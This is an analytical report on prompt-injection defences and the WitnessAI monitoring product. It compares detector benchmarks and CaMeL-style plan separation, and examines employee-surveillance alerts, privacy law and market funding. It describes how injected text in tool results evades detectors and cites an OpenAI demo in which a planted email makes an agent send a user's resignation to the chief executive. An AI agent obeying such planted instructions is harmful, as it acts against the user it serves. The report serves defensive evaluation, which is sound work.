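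Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat covered in 2026, show how inaccurate it can be to assume that attack attempts are independent. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, about 86% of attackers would have succeeded within 10 tries and practically all within 200. The actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

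Those tests measured attacks on a whole agent. Such an attack can get past a filter and still fail, because the model may ignore the instruction.

### How detectors perform on text that agents read

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt injection detectors that companies can download and run themselves. The study didn't include commercial services such as WitnessAI's, but it did cover the case that matters most for agents, where the detector screens a tool's output before the model reads it.

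Liu took tasks from AgentDojo, a simulation of office work, banking and travel booking, and replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. The data contained no planted attacks, so all 339 results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the same data, replayed the calls and counted a result as an attack if it differed from the clean version. The main comparison used 585 harmless results and 432 attacks.

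Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. It supplied 1,533 harmless results and 584 attacks. A third set, from the BIPIA benchmark, contained emails, tables and programming answers.

The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal settings. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of the harmless items in that set.

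| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
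| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best detectors are useful. Horizon-Labs caught most of the attacks in both agent simulations and raised almost no false alarms. But a company choosing a detector by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which missed nearly every AgentDojo attack at the same false positive rate. With its normal settings, PIGuard would also have stopped more than half of the harmless tasks. It scored a tool's reply confirming a password change as certain to be an attack.

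PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu excluded the attacks that appeared in that data, but the remaining ones came from the same generator and sat in the same kinds of documents. In τ-bench, PIGuard was no better at catching attacks whose wording it had seen in training (52.1%) than ones it hadn't (55.8%). The form of the surrounding text seems to matter more than the words of the attack. The missing details of WitnessAI's test set are therefore important, because a filter that catches 99% of the attacks typed into a chat window might catch far fewer inside a database record.

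WitnessAI says a good gateway should consider what the user was trying to do. Liu tested a version of this idea by showing two general-purpose language models both the user's request and the tool's result. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent simulations, fewer than the best specialised detectors, although Liu tried only one wording of the prompt.

Telling a detector where a text came from can greatly reduce false alarms. Sheltron wrongly flagged 85.6% of the harmless τ-bench results when Liu labelled their source as "other", but only 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. Engineers who submit tool results to WitnessAI as if they were prompts should therefore check whether false alarms increase.

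Liu's figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Liu set the 1% threshold using the same harmless results it was tested on, whereas a company would have to choose its threshold in advance. Real web pages and business records are also messier than simulated ones, and detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them.

### Harmless questions that look like attacks

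*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focused on false alarms. Shire and Kim, at Kookmin University in Seoul, tested seven detectors, including three they had trained. The main test had 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. A second set had 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as computer security and the design of AI instructions. Of these, 872 came from public collections, and the researchers wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks.

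Their best detector caught at least 96% of each of six types of attack and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it also flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones. These prompts were meant to be difficult, so the rates don't predict what a typical company would see. Still, a security team that asks an AI model how prompt injection works could get false alarms every day. So could a legal department, since another of the detectors flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts.

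Changing the threshold didn't solve this. The best detector gave about a third of the harmless security-related prompts a score above 0.9 out of 1, as high as the scores it gave real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on their three detectors. Every threshold that kept a detector accurate on the main test also made it wrongly flag at least 23% of the public security-related prompts on average.

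They also retrained two detectors with extra harmless examples. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but many remained on the public ones. A supplier that fixes false alarms with its own examples could likewise get excellent results in its own tests while its customers see much less improvement.

Two detectors appear in both studies. ProtectAI v2 caught 86% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test but only 0.5% of those in Liu's AgentDojo test. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% in the first and 69% in the second. The thresholds differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but such large differences show that a detection rate means little without a description of the test.

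*WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that text detectors generally did well when an attack contained an explicit instruction, but much worse when the instruction was missing or obscured by other text. Combining several detectors caught more attacks, but the combined false positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates because each detector flagged different harmless texts.

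### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Government agencies and AI companies mostly say that filters can't fully stop prompt injection, at least with current language models. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tells security teams that no "product or appliance" can fully remove the risk. He advises them to "beware" of any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to prefer suppliers that understand how their product reduces the risk. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

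WitnessAI usually says it blocks "nearly every" attempt at manipulation. But the standard company description in its press releases mentions policies that "stop novel threats like prompt injection", which is the kind of claim David C warns about.

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, published a mathematical argument for the same conclusion in May 2026. He built on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of axioms can't settle every question in mathematics, and that adding more axioms leaves new gaps. Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails, however large, withstands every possible adversarial prompt.

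The proof doesn't show how to find such a prompt or how long it would take, so a filter could have a hole that nobody discovers for years. Vassilev therefore recommends making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile by constantly searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when one fails. This is a reason to pay for a filter that its supplier keeps updating.

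OpenAI takes a similar view of its own products. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trained a model to search for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI uses the attacks the model finds to retrain the agent.

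OpenAI's later post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) discusses "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary material. WitnessAI sells its own filter as an "AI firewall". OpenAI writes that the most developed attacks "are not usually caught by such systems", because they resemble the lies that fraudsters tell people. To recognise a lie, a filter often needs facts it doesn't have, such as whether a colleague really asked for a file. OpenAI published no detection rates to support this and has its own safeguards to promote, but the explanation fits the *WAInjectBench* results for disguised instructions.

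The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from four other countries have gone further and recommended that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them unrestricted access. Their joint guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, warns that agents inherit a vulnerability to prompt injection from the language models inside them. Many companies buy products like WitnessAI's because they want agents to do more than the guidance recommends, and the agencies don't suggest that a filter makes this safe.

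### Separating the plan from the text

David C recommends safeguards that use fixed rules to limit an agent's actions, whatever the model has read. He notes that one of the first major designs of this kind came from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2025. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models so that the one choosing actions never sees untrusted text.

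Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to a colleague.

1. The first model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program: fetch the page, get a summary, send the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the page.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the page and returns a summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks whether the company's rules allow text from that source to go to that recipient.

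If the page contains a hidden instruction to email a confidential contract to an outsider, the second model may follow it, but that model has no way to send anything. The first model has already written the plan, and the instruction never reaches it. This works without detecting the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some work also doesn't suit a plan written in advance. If an employee asks an agent to "do whatever this email asks", the agent has to read the email before it can choose its actions.

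The design also leaves some attacks possible. A hidden instruction could make the summary false, for instance by telling the second model to leave out a price rise. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where, and at a large company that could take a long time.

This separation has to be part of an agent's software, so WitnessAI's proxy can't add it to an agent that another company built. Engineers could use it in their own agents. A simpler rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent that opens an email from a stranger would lose access to the customer database, because the stranger has no access to it.

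### The case for filters as one layer

Several imperfect defences can work well together if they fail in different ways. If a filter catches 80% of planted instructions and the model would follow 4% of them without the filter, fewer than 1% succeed, as long as the attacks that get past the filter aren't also the ones most likely to fool the model. But they may be, since a message written like normal business correspondence could fool both.

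Anthropic's results with its model Claude Opus 5 are encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in tests on an agent using a web browser, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model without additional protection. When Anthropic turned on Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

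The headline result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still too optimistic. Even if those scenarios were typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The published figures also don't separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of blocking dangerous actions, so they are better evidence for the combination than for filters alone.

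OpenAI combines defences in a similar way. It trains its models to refuse attempts to steal information, and it separately checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects people to sometimes deceive its staff and so limits the refunds staff can give.

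A WitnessAI customer can use the filter to block crude attacks and alert the security team to someone who keeps trying. Allow lists and narrow credentials limit the damage from attacks the filter misses. A second filter of the same kind would probably help less, because false alarms added up in *WAInjectBench*.

A company can measure much of this before it lets a filter block anything. Liu recommends testing a detector on the agent's own tool results and counting how many tasks it would stop. A bank could run a week of its agents' ordinary tool results through WitnessAI's filter, then repeat the test with harmless instructions planted in some of them. This would show how often the filter flags ordinary results and how often it misses planted instructions.

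## What the monitoring means for employees

WitnessAI's records can help a company investigate its agents, but they also let an employer read what named employees ask AI models. In its manual, WitnessAI gives the example of a team manager who wants to see how the team uses AI. The manager picks a date range and a group, opens a few conversations and reads the prompts in full.

### What an employer can learn

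People tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email to their boss. *Before They Resign, They Signal* (Ali and Morales, 2025), a post on WitnessAI's blog, describes AI tools as the place where employees "vent, ask questions, and even express frustration". An employee might ask ChatGPT to explain a diagnosis or soften a complaint about a manager. If the traffic goes through WitnessAI's proxy, the employer can read both the question and the answer.

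Agent records can be just as personal. An agent that searches an employee's mailbox for an invoice might also send the model a message from the employee's doctor, and the proxy could capture that message.

The *Users* page of WitnessAI's manual describes a view that groups conversations by person and shows each person's intentions, usage patterns and risk profile. A reviewer can sort the list by risk and open the worst-rated conversations first. In October 2025, WitnessAI added a list of every AI app each person uses (WitnessAI, 2025). Even without the prompts themselves, that list could show that someone uses an app for writing job applications.

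### The Organizational Behavior guardrail

WitnessAI's Organizational Behavior guardrail scores an employee's behaviour over many prompts to detect patterns, such as signs that the employee wants to leave. Its alerts appear in WitnessAI's console or go to the system where the employer collects security alerts.

WitnessAI's *Organizational Behavior GuardRail (Beta)*, as it stood in December 2025, lists seven alerts:

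| Alert | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Burnout Disengagement | three or more relevant prompts in a short period, such as a week |
| Potentially Departing Employee | two or more prompts about learning new skills or changing careers |
| Workplace Conflict | three or more prompts about resolving conflicts, workplace issues or reporting problems |
| External Opportunity Exploration | two or more prompts about side projects or freelancing within a few days |
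| Malicious Intent | one or more high-risk prompts about fraud or deliberate harm |
| Knowledge Hoarding | two or more prompts about hiding or withholding information |
| Violation of Company Policies | two or more prompts that suggest an attempt to get around the rules |

The "departing" alert also covers people who want a different job at the same company. A March 2025 white paper from WitnessAI describes a broader feature with "ten key dimensions". The feature's categories include "Disengagement or Burnout" and "Intellectual Property Theft or Sabotage".

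In January 2026, WitnessAI said it would soon add severity levels to the guardrail's alerts. In March, it fixed a fault that had stopped some alerts from appearing after the third relevant prompt, so the feature was evidently running somewhere. *WitnessAI's How to Detect Insider Threats through AI Interactions*, a webinar page that promotes the guardrail, was still online in July. According to an August summary of its website, the company still advertised the detection of a "Potentially Departing Employee".

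The guardrail doesn't appear in two later descriptions of the product, the September listing on AWS and WitnessAI's *Adopt AI Without Compromising Security*. WitnessAI was probably still offering the guardrail in the summer, but it's unclear whether a new customer could get it in December.

### The company's case

Ali and Morales say that lawyers or HR often ask security teams what an employee did five months ago. They argue that stored AI conversations can help answer the question.

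Ali and Morales give the example of an employee who asks an AI model, "How do I tell my manager I am leaving in two weeks?" and a few days later copies files to a USB drive. They say neither event would justify an investigation by itself, but the two together might. They recommend working with HR to act on such warnings early.

Combining the two signals makes sense, because many people copy files and many think about leaving. But a company could get some of the same benefit by comparing its USB alerts with HR's list of people who have resigned. This would miss anyone who hasn't given notice, but nobody would have to read employees' prompts. Ali and Morales don't say how many thefts their method has caught.

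The white paper also presents the guardrail as a way to support staff by detecting burnout early and finding teams that need more help. An overworked team could benefit if its employer noticed and hired someone. Team totals would be enough for that, but the guardrail's alerts concern individual employees.

WitnessAI stores each customer's data in a separate system, which it calls "single-tenant isolation", and says the customer keeps control of it. It also offers storage in different regions for companies that must keep data in a particular country. Separate storage reduces the risk that one customer sees another's conversations, but it doesn't protect employees from their employer, which is the customer. Alerts sent to another security system also leave copies outside WitnessAI's storage.

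### Wrong guesses about people

The published triggers are easy to set off by accident. A programmer who asks two questions about a new programming language is learning a new skill. An HR officer writing a guide to burnout might ask ten questions about it in an afternoon. The "Workplace Conflict" trigger includes questions about reporting problems, so it could flag someone who wants to know how to report harassment or a safety violation.

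Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and 200 of them are planning to leave. Half of those 200 ask two questions about skills or careers, and so do 10% of everyone else. The guardrail flags 100 people who are planning to leave and 980 who aren't, so about 9% of the alerts are right. If one in 100 of those planning to leave also intends to take confidential files, the 1,080 alerts include about one such person. These numbers are invented, and WitnessAI's manual gives no error rates for the real alerts.

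A good model might do better than simple counting. Forrester's *AI Will Rewrite Employee Experience, And Deep Listening Shows How* claims that current language models can tell burnout from ordinary stress. But an employee's prompts show only a small part of their life, and an employee who asks for advice about burnout may be asking on a friend's behalf.

Security companies were judging employees' behaviour before they could read chatbot conversations. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) examined products that profile employees to detect threats from inside a company. Chatbot conversations give such products much more intimate information to analyse.

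### Use in personnel decisions

Employers already use records of employees' AI use to judge them. *When Less Is More (2026)* studied a medical-device company that gave an AI assistant to roughly 5,000 employees. Few used it voluntarily, so the company required at least 200 queries a month and financially penalized those who fell short. It later lowered the target at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare them. Under the lower target, employees used the assistant less and the mix of uses changed.

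Workers can meet such a target by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions unrelated to their jobs. This would also corrupt the data behind a behavioural score. If someone fills a quota with questions about learning Spanish, the guardrail could flag that person as about to leave.

People may also work differently when they know an AI model will judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 images. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30% for its image earned a $1 bonus.

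Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, versus 229) and spent less time on each one (85 seconds, versus 94). For captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant difference. Their use of outside tools, which the researchers measured mainly by looking for pasted text, nearly doubled, rising by 9.7 percentage points.

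The experiment compared two kinds of grader, so it can't show how monitored workers differ from unmonitored ones. It also lasted little more than an hour, and the workers had no ongoing relationship with an employer. Still, Almog and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Dickinson and Villeval in which monitoring reduced effort once it passed a certain level.

### Whether staff will go elsewhere

An employee who knows about the guardrail can use a personal phone to ask about a new career, so the alerts would mostly concern people who don't know about it or have nothing to hide. A careful thief would also use a personal phone, and staff who get into the habit of using their own phones for work might put company data into them too.

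Some evidence suggests that privacy concerns change how people use AI at work. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) studied 224 people who used ChatGPT in their jobs. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, especially if their employer had no policy on generative AI. The study measured general privacy concerns, not fear of employer monitoring, and it didn't test whether people switched to other tools. But it suggests that employers who monitor prompts without explaining the rules could discourage the AI use they want to encourage.

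### What European law requires

Paes (2026) argues in *Mapping Risks to Policy Mitigations for Enterprise Surveillance* that European and Californian privacy laws protect consumers well but leave constantly monitored employees unsure how much privacy they can expect. The laws do set some limits, though several of the most specific ones aren't in force yet.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, requires employers to tell staff what data they collect and why. Employers may collect only what they need for that purpose, and they can't reuse the data for an incompatible one. Ecovis' *AI in the Workplace*, a guide for employers, recommends asking whether the monitoring is necessary and whether something less intrusive would work.

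A bank could fairly easily justify logging its agents' tool calls to investigate data theft. It would have more trouble justifying a scan of everyone's prompts for signs of burnout, because it could run an anonymous survey instead. An alert about burnout may count as health data, which has stronger protection. If the bank told staff that it kept the logs for security, using those logs to decide whom to promote could break the rule on reuse.

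The GDPR also gives employees the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Hogan Lovells' *AI and data privacy* says this effectively bans hiring and firing without human oversight. A manager who dismisses everyone the software flags, without looking into each case, would be taking a legal risk.

The EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban wouldn't cover a burnout alert based on written text. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

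The act also classes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance as "high-risk". The Organizational Behavior guardrail may well fall into that category, although Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment does. An ordinary log of tool calls is less likely to qualify.

Employers will have to inform workers' representatives before they start using a high-risk system, as Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment to 2 December 2027. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the rules will cover a private employer's existing system only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer that installs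 the guardrail before then might therefore avoid these duties for years.

National law can give employees more protection sooner. In Germany a works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. A Hamburg court denied a works council this right over ChatGPT, but the law firm Freshfields thinks the decision applies only if the employer can't see who uses the AI system and how. WitnessAI gives the employer that information, so a German works council would probably have a say. Even if the council agreed, the monitoring would still have to comply with the GDPR, according to National Law Review.

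### What California requires

California's Consumer Privacy Act covers employees of the larger companies subject to it. These employers must already tell staff what personal information they collect and why, and may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

In September 2025 the state approved more specific rules, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice Publication/Regulations Submission* (2025) lists by section. The rules on risk assessments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a company to assess the risks of automated tools that infer certain traits from systematically observing employees. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* says these traits include mental health, reliability and performance. A guardrail that reads employees' prompts every day for signs of burnout seems to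 fit this description closely.

A company that started using such a tool in 2026 had to complete the assessment first. A company that was already using one before 2026 has until 31 December 2027 to complete it, according to Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*. It then has until 1 April 2028 to send the state certain information about the assessment, but not the assessment itself, so employees may never see it.

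Further rules starting on 1 January 2027 cover automated tools that make employment decisions without meaningful human involvement. The law firm Littler says employers will have to give notice before using such a tool, and in some cases let employees opt out or see information about its use. These rules may not apply if a manager seriously considers an alert along with other evidence before deciding whom to promote.

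### Logging actions and scoring a state of mind

An employee can't easily disprove a burnout alert, because it is a guess about how they feel. A log entry showing that their agent deleted a customer record is easier to check, because an investigator can compare it with the database's own log and the employee can explain what happened.

Two of the guardrail's alerts, "Malicious Intent" and "Violation of Company Policies", are closer to ordinary security work, though they could flag an auditor who has good reason to ask how people hide fraud. "Burnout Disengagement" and "Potentially Departing Employee" concern a person's mood or plans. Administrators switch on each alert separately, so a company can use the first two without the others. It can also leave the whole guardrail off and still record tool calls and block unapproved MCP servers.

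Even then, a manager could search the stored conversations by hand for signs of burnout. An employer can reduce this risk by deleting old conversations and by letting only the security team open named ones, and only after a specific incident. Ali and Morales want companies to keep conversations for a long time to answer questions about the past. But a long archive also gives an employer who already wants to dismiss someone more material to search for a reason.

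## The market for agent security and WitnessAI's place in it

When WitnessAI announced its $58 million round in January 2026, that was a large amount for a company that secures AI agents. By August, at least four rivals had announced bigger rounds, and large security companies were buying startups that do similar work.

### The round and the 2025 total

PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, estimated that companies securing AI agents raised nearly $250 million in almost two dozen deals in 2025, as of 15 December, according to Axios's article on WitnessAI's round. WitnessAI's $58 million equals about 23% of that total and is about five times the average deal.

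The comparison is rough because WitnessAI raised the money for its whole business, which includes monitoring employees' chatbot conversations and filtering prompts to companies' own models. In January its product was securing only hundreds of agent sessions. If half of the $58 million went to agent features, the comparable figure would be about 12%, but the company hasn't published a breakdown. The round also came after the year PitchBook counted.

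PitchBook's figure may have risen since, because databases often add deals late. In January, Momentum Cyber, an investment bank that advises cybersecurity companies, counted 734 cybersecurity financings worth $18 billion in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the summer, its *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) put the 2025 total at 820 financings worth $20.7 billion.

### How much investors put in during 2026

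No equivalent PitchBook total for 2026 is public yet. In the first half of the year, the bank Momentum Cyber counted $3.0 billion in 79 financings of "AI Security" companies, a much broader category. That was about 40% of all the money raised in cybersecurity. WitnessAI's round equals about 2% of the $3.0 billion.

More than a third of the $3.0 billion came from three rounds. Cyera, which protects company data, raised $600 million. Tenex, which agreed in 2025 to run WitnessAI's product for its clients, raised $250 million for its own AI security operations. Armadin, which uses AI to imitate attackers, raised $190 million. Of the three, only Cyera competes closely with companies that control agents.

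A narrower estimate counts only the larger funding rounds of companies that clearly sell control over AI agents. JetStream raised $34 million (Nolan, 2026, *CrowdStrike and SentinelOne veterans raise $34M to tackle enterprise AI's governance gap*), Straiker raised $64 million (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*), and Rein Security raised $25 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). The July edition of Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Monthly Market Review* (2026) includes Neo and Onyx, and Zenity (2026) announced its round itself.

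| Company | Month in 2026 | Amount | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| WitnessAI | January | $58 million | monitoring and control of employees' and agents' AI traffic |
| JetStream | March | $34 million | live maps of what a company's AI systems are doing |
| Straiker | June | $64 million | finding, testing and protecting agents |
| Neo | July | $100 million | control of agent software |
| Onyx | July | $113 million | rules for agents and detection of risky behaviour |
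| Zenity | August | $125 million | control of agents' actions across many platforms |
| Rein Security | October | $25 million | security for agents |

These seven rounds add up to $519 million, about twice PitchBook's total for 2025, although PitchBook might not count all seven companies as agent security. WitnessAI's round is about 11% of the $519 million. The real total is probably higher, since the list leaves out most small rounds.

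### Rival rounds and their investors

Zenity's round was more than twice the size of WitnessAI's. The venture firm Norwest led it, and the new investors included SoftBank Vision Fund 2. The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp., part of the same group, uses Zenity's product and praises it in the announcement. SoftBank Corp. has a financial interest in Zenity's success, as NTT DATA Japan does in WitnessAI's.

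Zenity says its revenue tripled in each of the past two years and is on track to triple again. WitnessAI claims faster growth, more than 500% in a year, but neither company gives a starting figure. Zenity says it employs more than 230 people. It also quotes an April report in which the research firm Gartner called Zenity the company to beat in governing agents. This is an analyst's opinion about the market, and Zenity cites no test results from the report.

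JetStream raised $34 million in its seed round, normally a startup's first significant funding. That was more than WitnessAI raised in its Series A. Redpoint Ventures led the round, and the investors also included the chief executives of the security companies CrowdStrike and Wiz and the vice chairman of Okta, which manages companies' logins. All three companies could compete with JetStream or buy it.

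WitnessAI's $58 million round in January looks large beside most cybersecurity deals. If it counts as a Series B, it was about twice the $27.5 million median that Momentum Cyber reports for Series B rounds in the first half of 2026.

The number of competitors has grown quickly too. Richard Stiennon of the research firm IT-Harvest counted 86 AI security vendors in April 2025 and more than 330 at the start of 2026, according to his foreword to the January edition of Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Monthly Market Review* (2026). More are coming, as AI security companies accounted for more than a third of US cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter of 2026, and most of those companies were working on agents, according to *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026).

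### Specialist startups

The startups put their controls in different places. WitnessAI's main control is a network proxy. JetStream builds a live graph that shows which agents are running, which models, data and tools they use, who or what is behind each action, and what each workflow costs. Zenity says it can allow, change or block an agent's action before it happens, though its announcement doesn't explain how it connects to each type of agent.

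A startup can cover models and agents from many suppliers because it doesn't sell its own. But it needs access that other companies control. WitnessAI depends on the customer's gateway to send it traffic, and a product that connects to Copilot depends on Microsoft to keep open the interface it needs.

### Established security companies

Large security companies can add agent controls to products their customers already have. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a broker that sits between an agent and a remote MCP server. It works like this:

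1. A developer registers the server, which starts out disabled.
2. A security administrator reviews it and enables it.
3. The agent signs in to the broker on behalf of an employee.
4. The broker passes the agent's request to the server, so the agent never holds the server's credentials.
5. The broker records which server the agent used and which tools it called.

This could limit the damage from prompt injection, because an attacker who takes over the agent would find no long-lived login to steal. It also adds a login check to servers that lack one. Palo Alto Networks cites Bloomberry research that found 38% of MCP servers had no authentication.

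The broker can record only the traffic that customers route through it, and its description covers remote servers. It wouldn't record the activity of an MCP server that runs entirely on a laptop, or an employee pasting a contract into ChatGPT. To help secure laptops, Palo Alto Networks has bought Koi, which sells protection for agents on employees' devices and discovered the malicious `postmark-mcp` package.

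### Cloud and network providers

F5 sells equipment and software that manage and protect traffic to companies' applications. In June 2026 it launched an AI security platform and bought SurePath AI, a startup that uses network traffic to detect AI use. Techzine reports that SurePath AI's technology detects both approved and unapproved tools without connecting directly to each application. This approach is close to WitnessAI's, and F5 already handles application traffic for many potential customers.

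Other providers put their controls elsewhere. Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering websites, bought LayerX, whose software controls AI use in the browser. The software can read what an employee types before the browser encrypts it, but it doesn't cover agents that run from the command line, because they don't use a browser. Cloudflare's WriteGuard checks tool calls at the MCP server.

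A cloud provider can also look for agents among the programs that customers run on its machines, where a network product like WitnessAI's has trouble finding them. Google now owns Wiz, a cloud security company, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026) reported a new Wiz product of this general kind on 18 November. Such a product is much less useful for an agent that runs on a laptop and never touches the customer's cloud accounts.

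### AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic put controls inside their models and agent software, such as ChatGPT's confirmation requests and Anthropic's Auto Mode.

An agent's developer has the best view of what the agent does. If ChatGPT calls a tool from OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can check the call even though it never crosses the customer's network. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls don't cover each other's products, so a company that uses both ChatGPT and Claude has to manage two sets of rules and trust each developer to police its own product.

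OpenAI has been buying security companies. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy one in March. In June it bought Ona, which Momentum Cyber lists under AI security. Nolan writes that JetStream may eventually face competition from AI developers, Microsoft and Google. WitnessAI may face the same competition, and either company would struggle to compete on price with a security control that comes free with the agent.

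### The claim to be the only vendor

WitnessAI says it is the only vendor that covers every AI interaction. Caccia made a more modest claim to Axios, saying that people, agents, apps and models were merging into one problem and that "we built a product that kind of covers all of it".

WitnessAI doesn't cover every interaction. For example, it has only limited visibility into Copilot agents. It could still have the broadest coverage of any vendor, but at least two rivals make similar claims.

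Zenity lists Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, the programming agents Claude, Codex and Cursor, and custom agents on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud platforms. The list includes the two areas where WitnessAI is weakest, agents inside business software and agents in the cloud. But Zenity's announcement concentrates on agents and doesn't describe how Zenity would catch an employee pasting customer data into an unapproved chatbot, which is one of WitnessAI's main uses.

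F5 claims to cover AI applications, models, agents and the interfaces that connect them. It says SurePath AI specialises in network-based discovery, intent classification and the detection of shadow AI, a description that could also fit WitnessAI.

F5's documentation also shows gaps in SurePath AI, which can use a PAC file, as Witness Anywhere does, to send AI traffic to its proxy. By default, programs that use a Windows networking component called WinHTTP go straight to the AI service, so SurePath AI neither checks nor records what they send. If a WinHTTP component downloads the PAC file, every program that uses that file goes straight to the AI service, including those that work with the proxy. Administrators can override this setting.

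Other companies also cover employees, models and agents together, and each product probably misses something that another would catch. A buyer could compare the products on its own systems by running the same 20 or so tasks with each one, including tasks that use a Copilot agent, a local MCP server and a command-line program, and counting how many appear in each console.

### Who has bought AI security startups

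Momentum Cyber counted 30 acquisitions of AI security companies in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 10 in all of 2025. The table lists some of the main ones and several that the bank puts in neighbouring categories. The 2026 prices come from the bank's two reviews. The 2025 prices come from SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025), Fortune (2025) and the analyst site Software Strategies Blog (2026), whose Protect AI price is an estimate.

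| Year | Startup | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | estimated $500–700 million |
| 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million |
| 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | not disclosed |
| 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | not disclosed |
| 2026 | SGNL | CrowdStrike | $740 million |
| 2026 | AllTrue.ai | Varonis | $126 million |
| 2026 | Koi | Palo Alto Networks | $400 million |
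| 2026 | Astrix | Cisco | $400 million |
| 2026 | LayerX | Akamai | $205 million |
| 2026 | Entro | SailPoint | $200 million |
| 2026 | SurePath AI | F5 | not disclosed |
| 2026 | Oasis | Cyera | $1 billion |
| 2026 | Permiso | Okta | $200 million |

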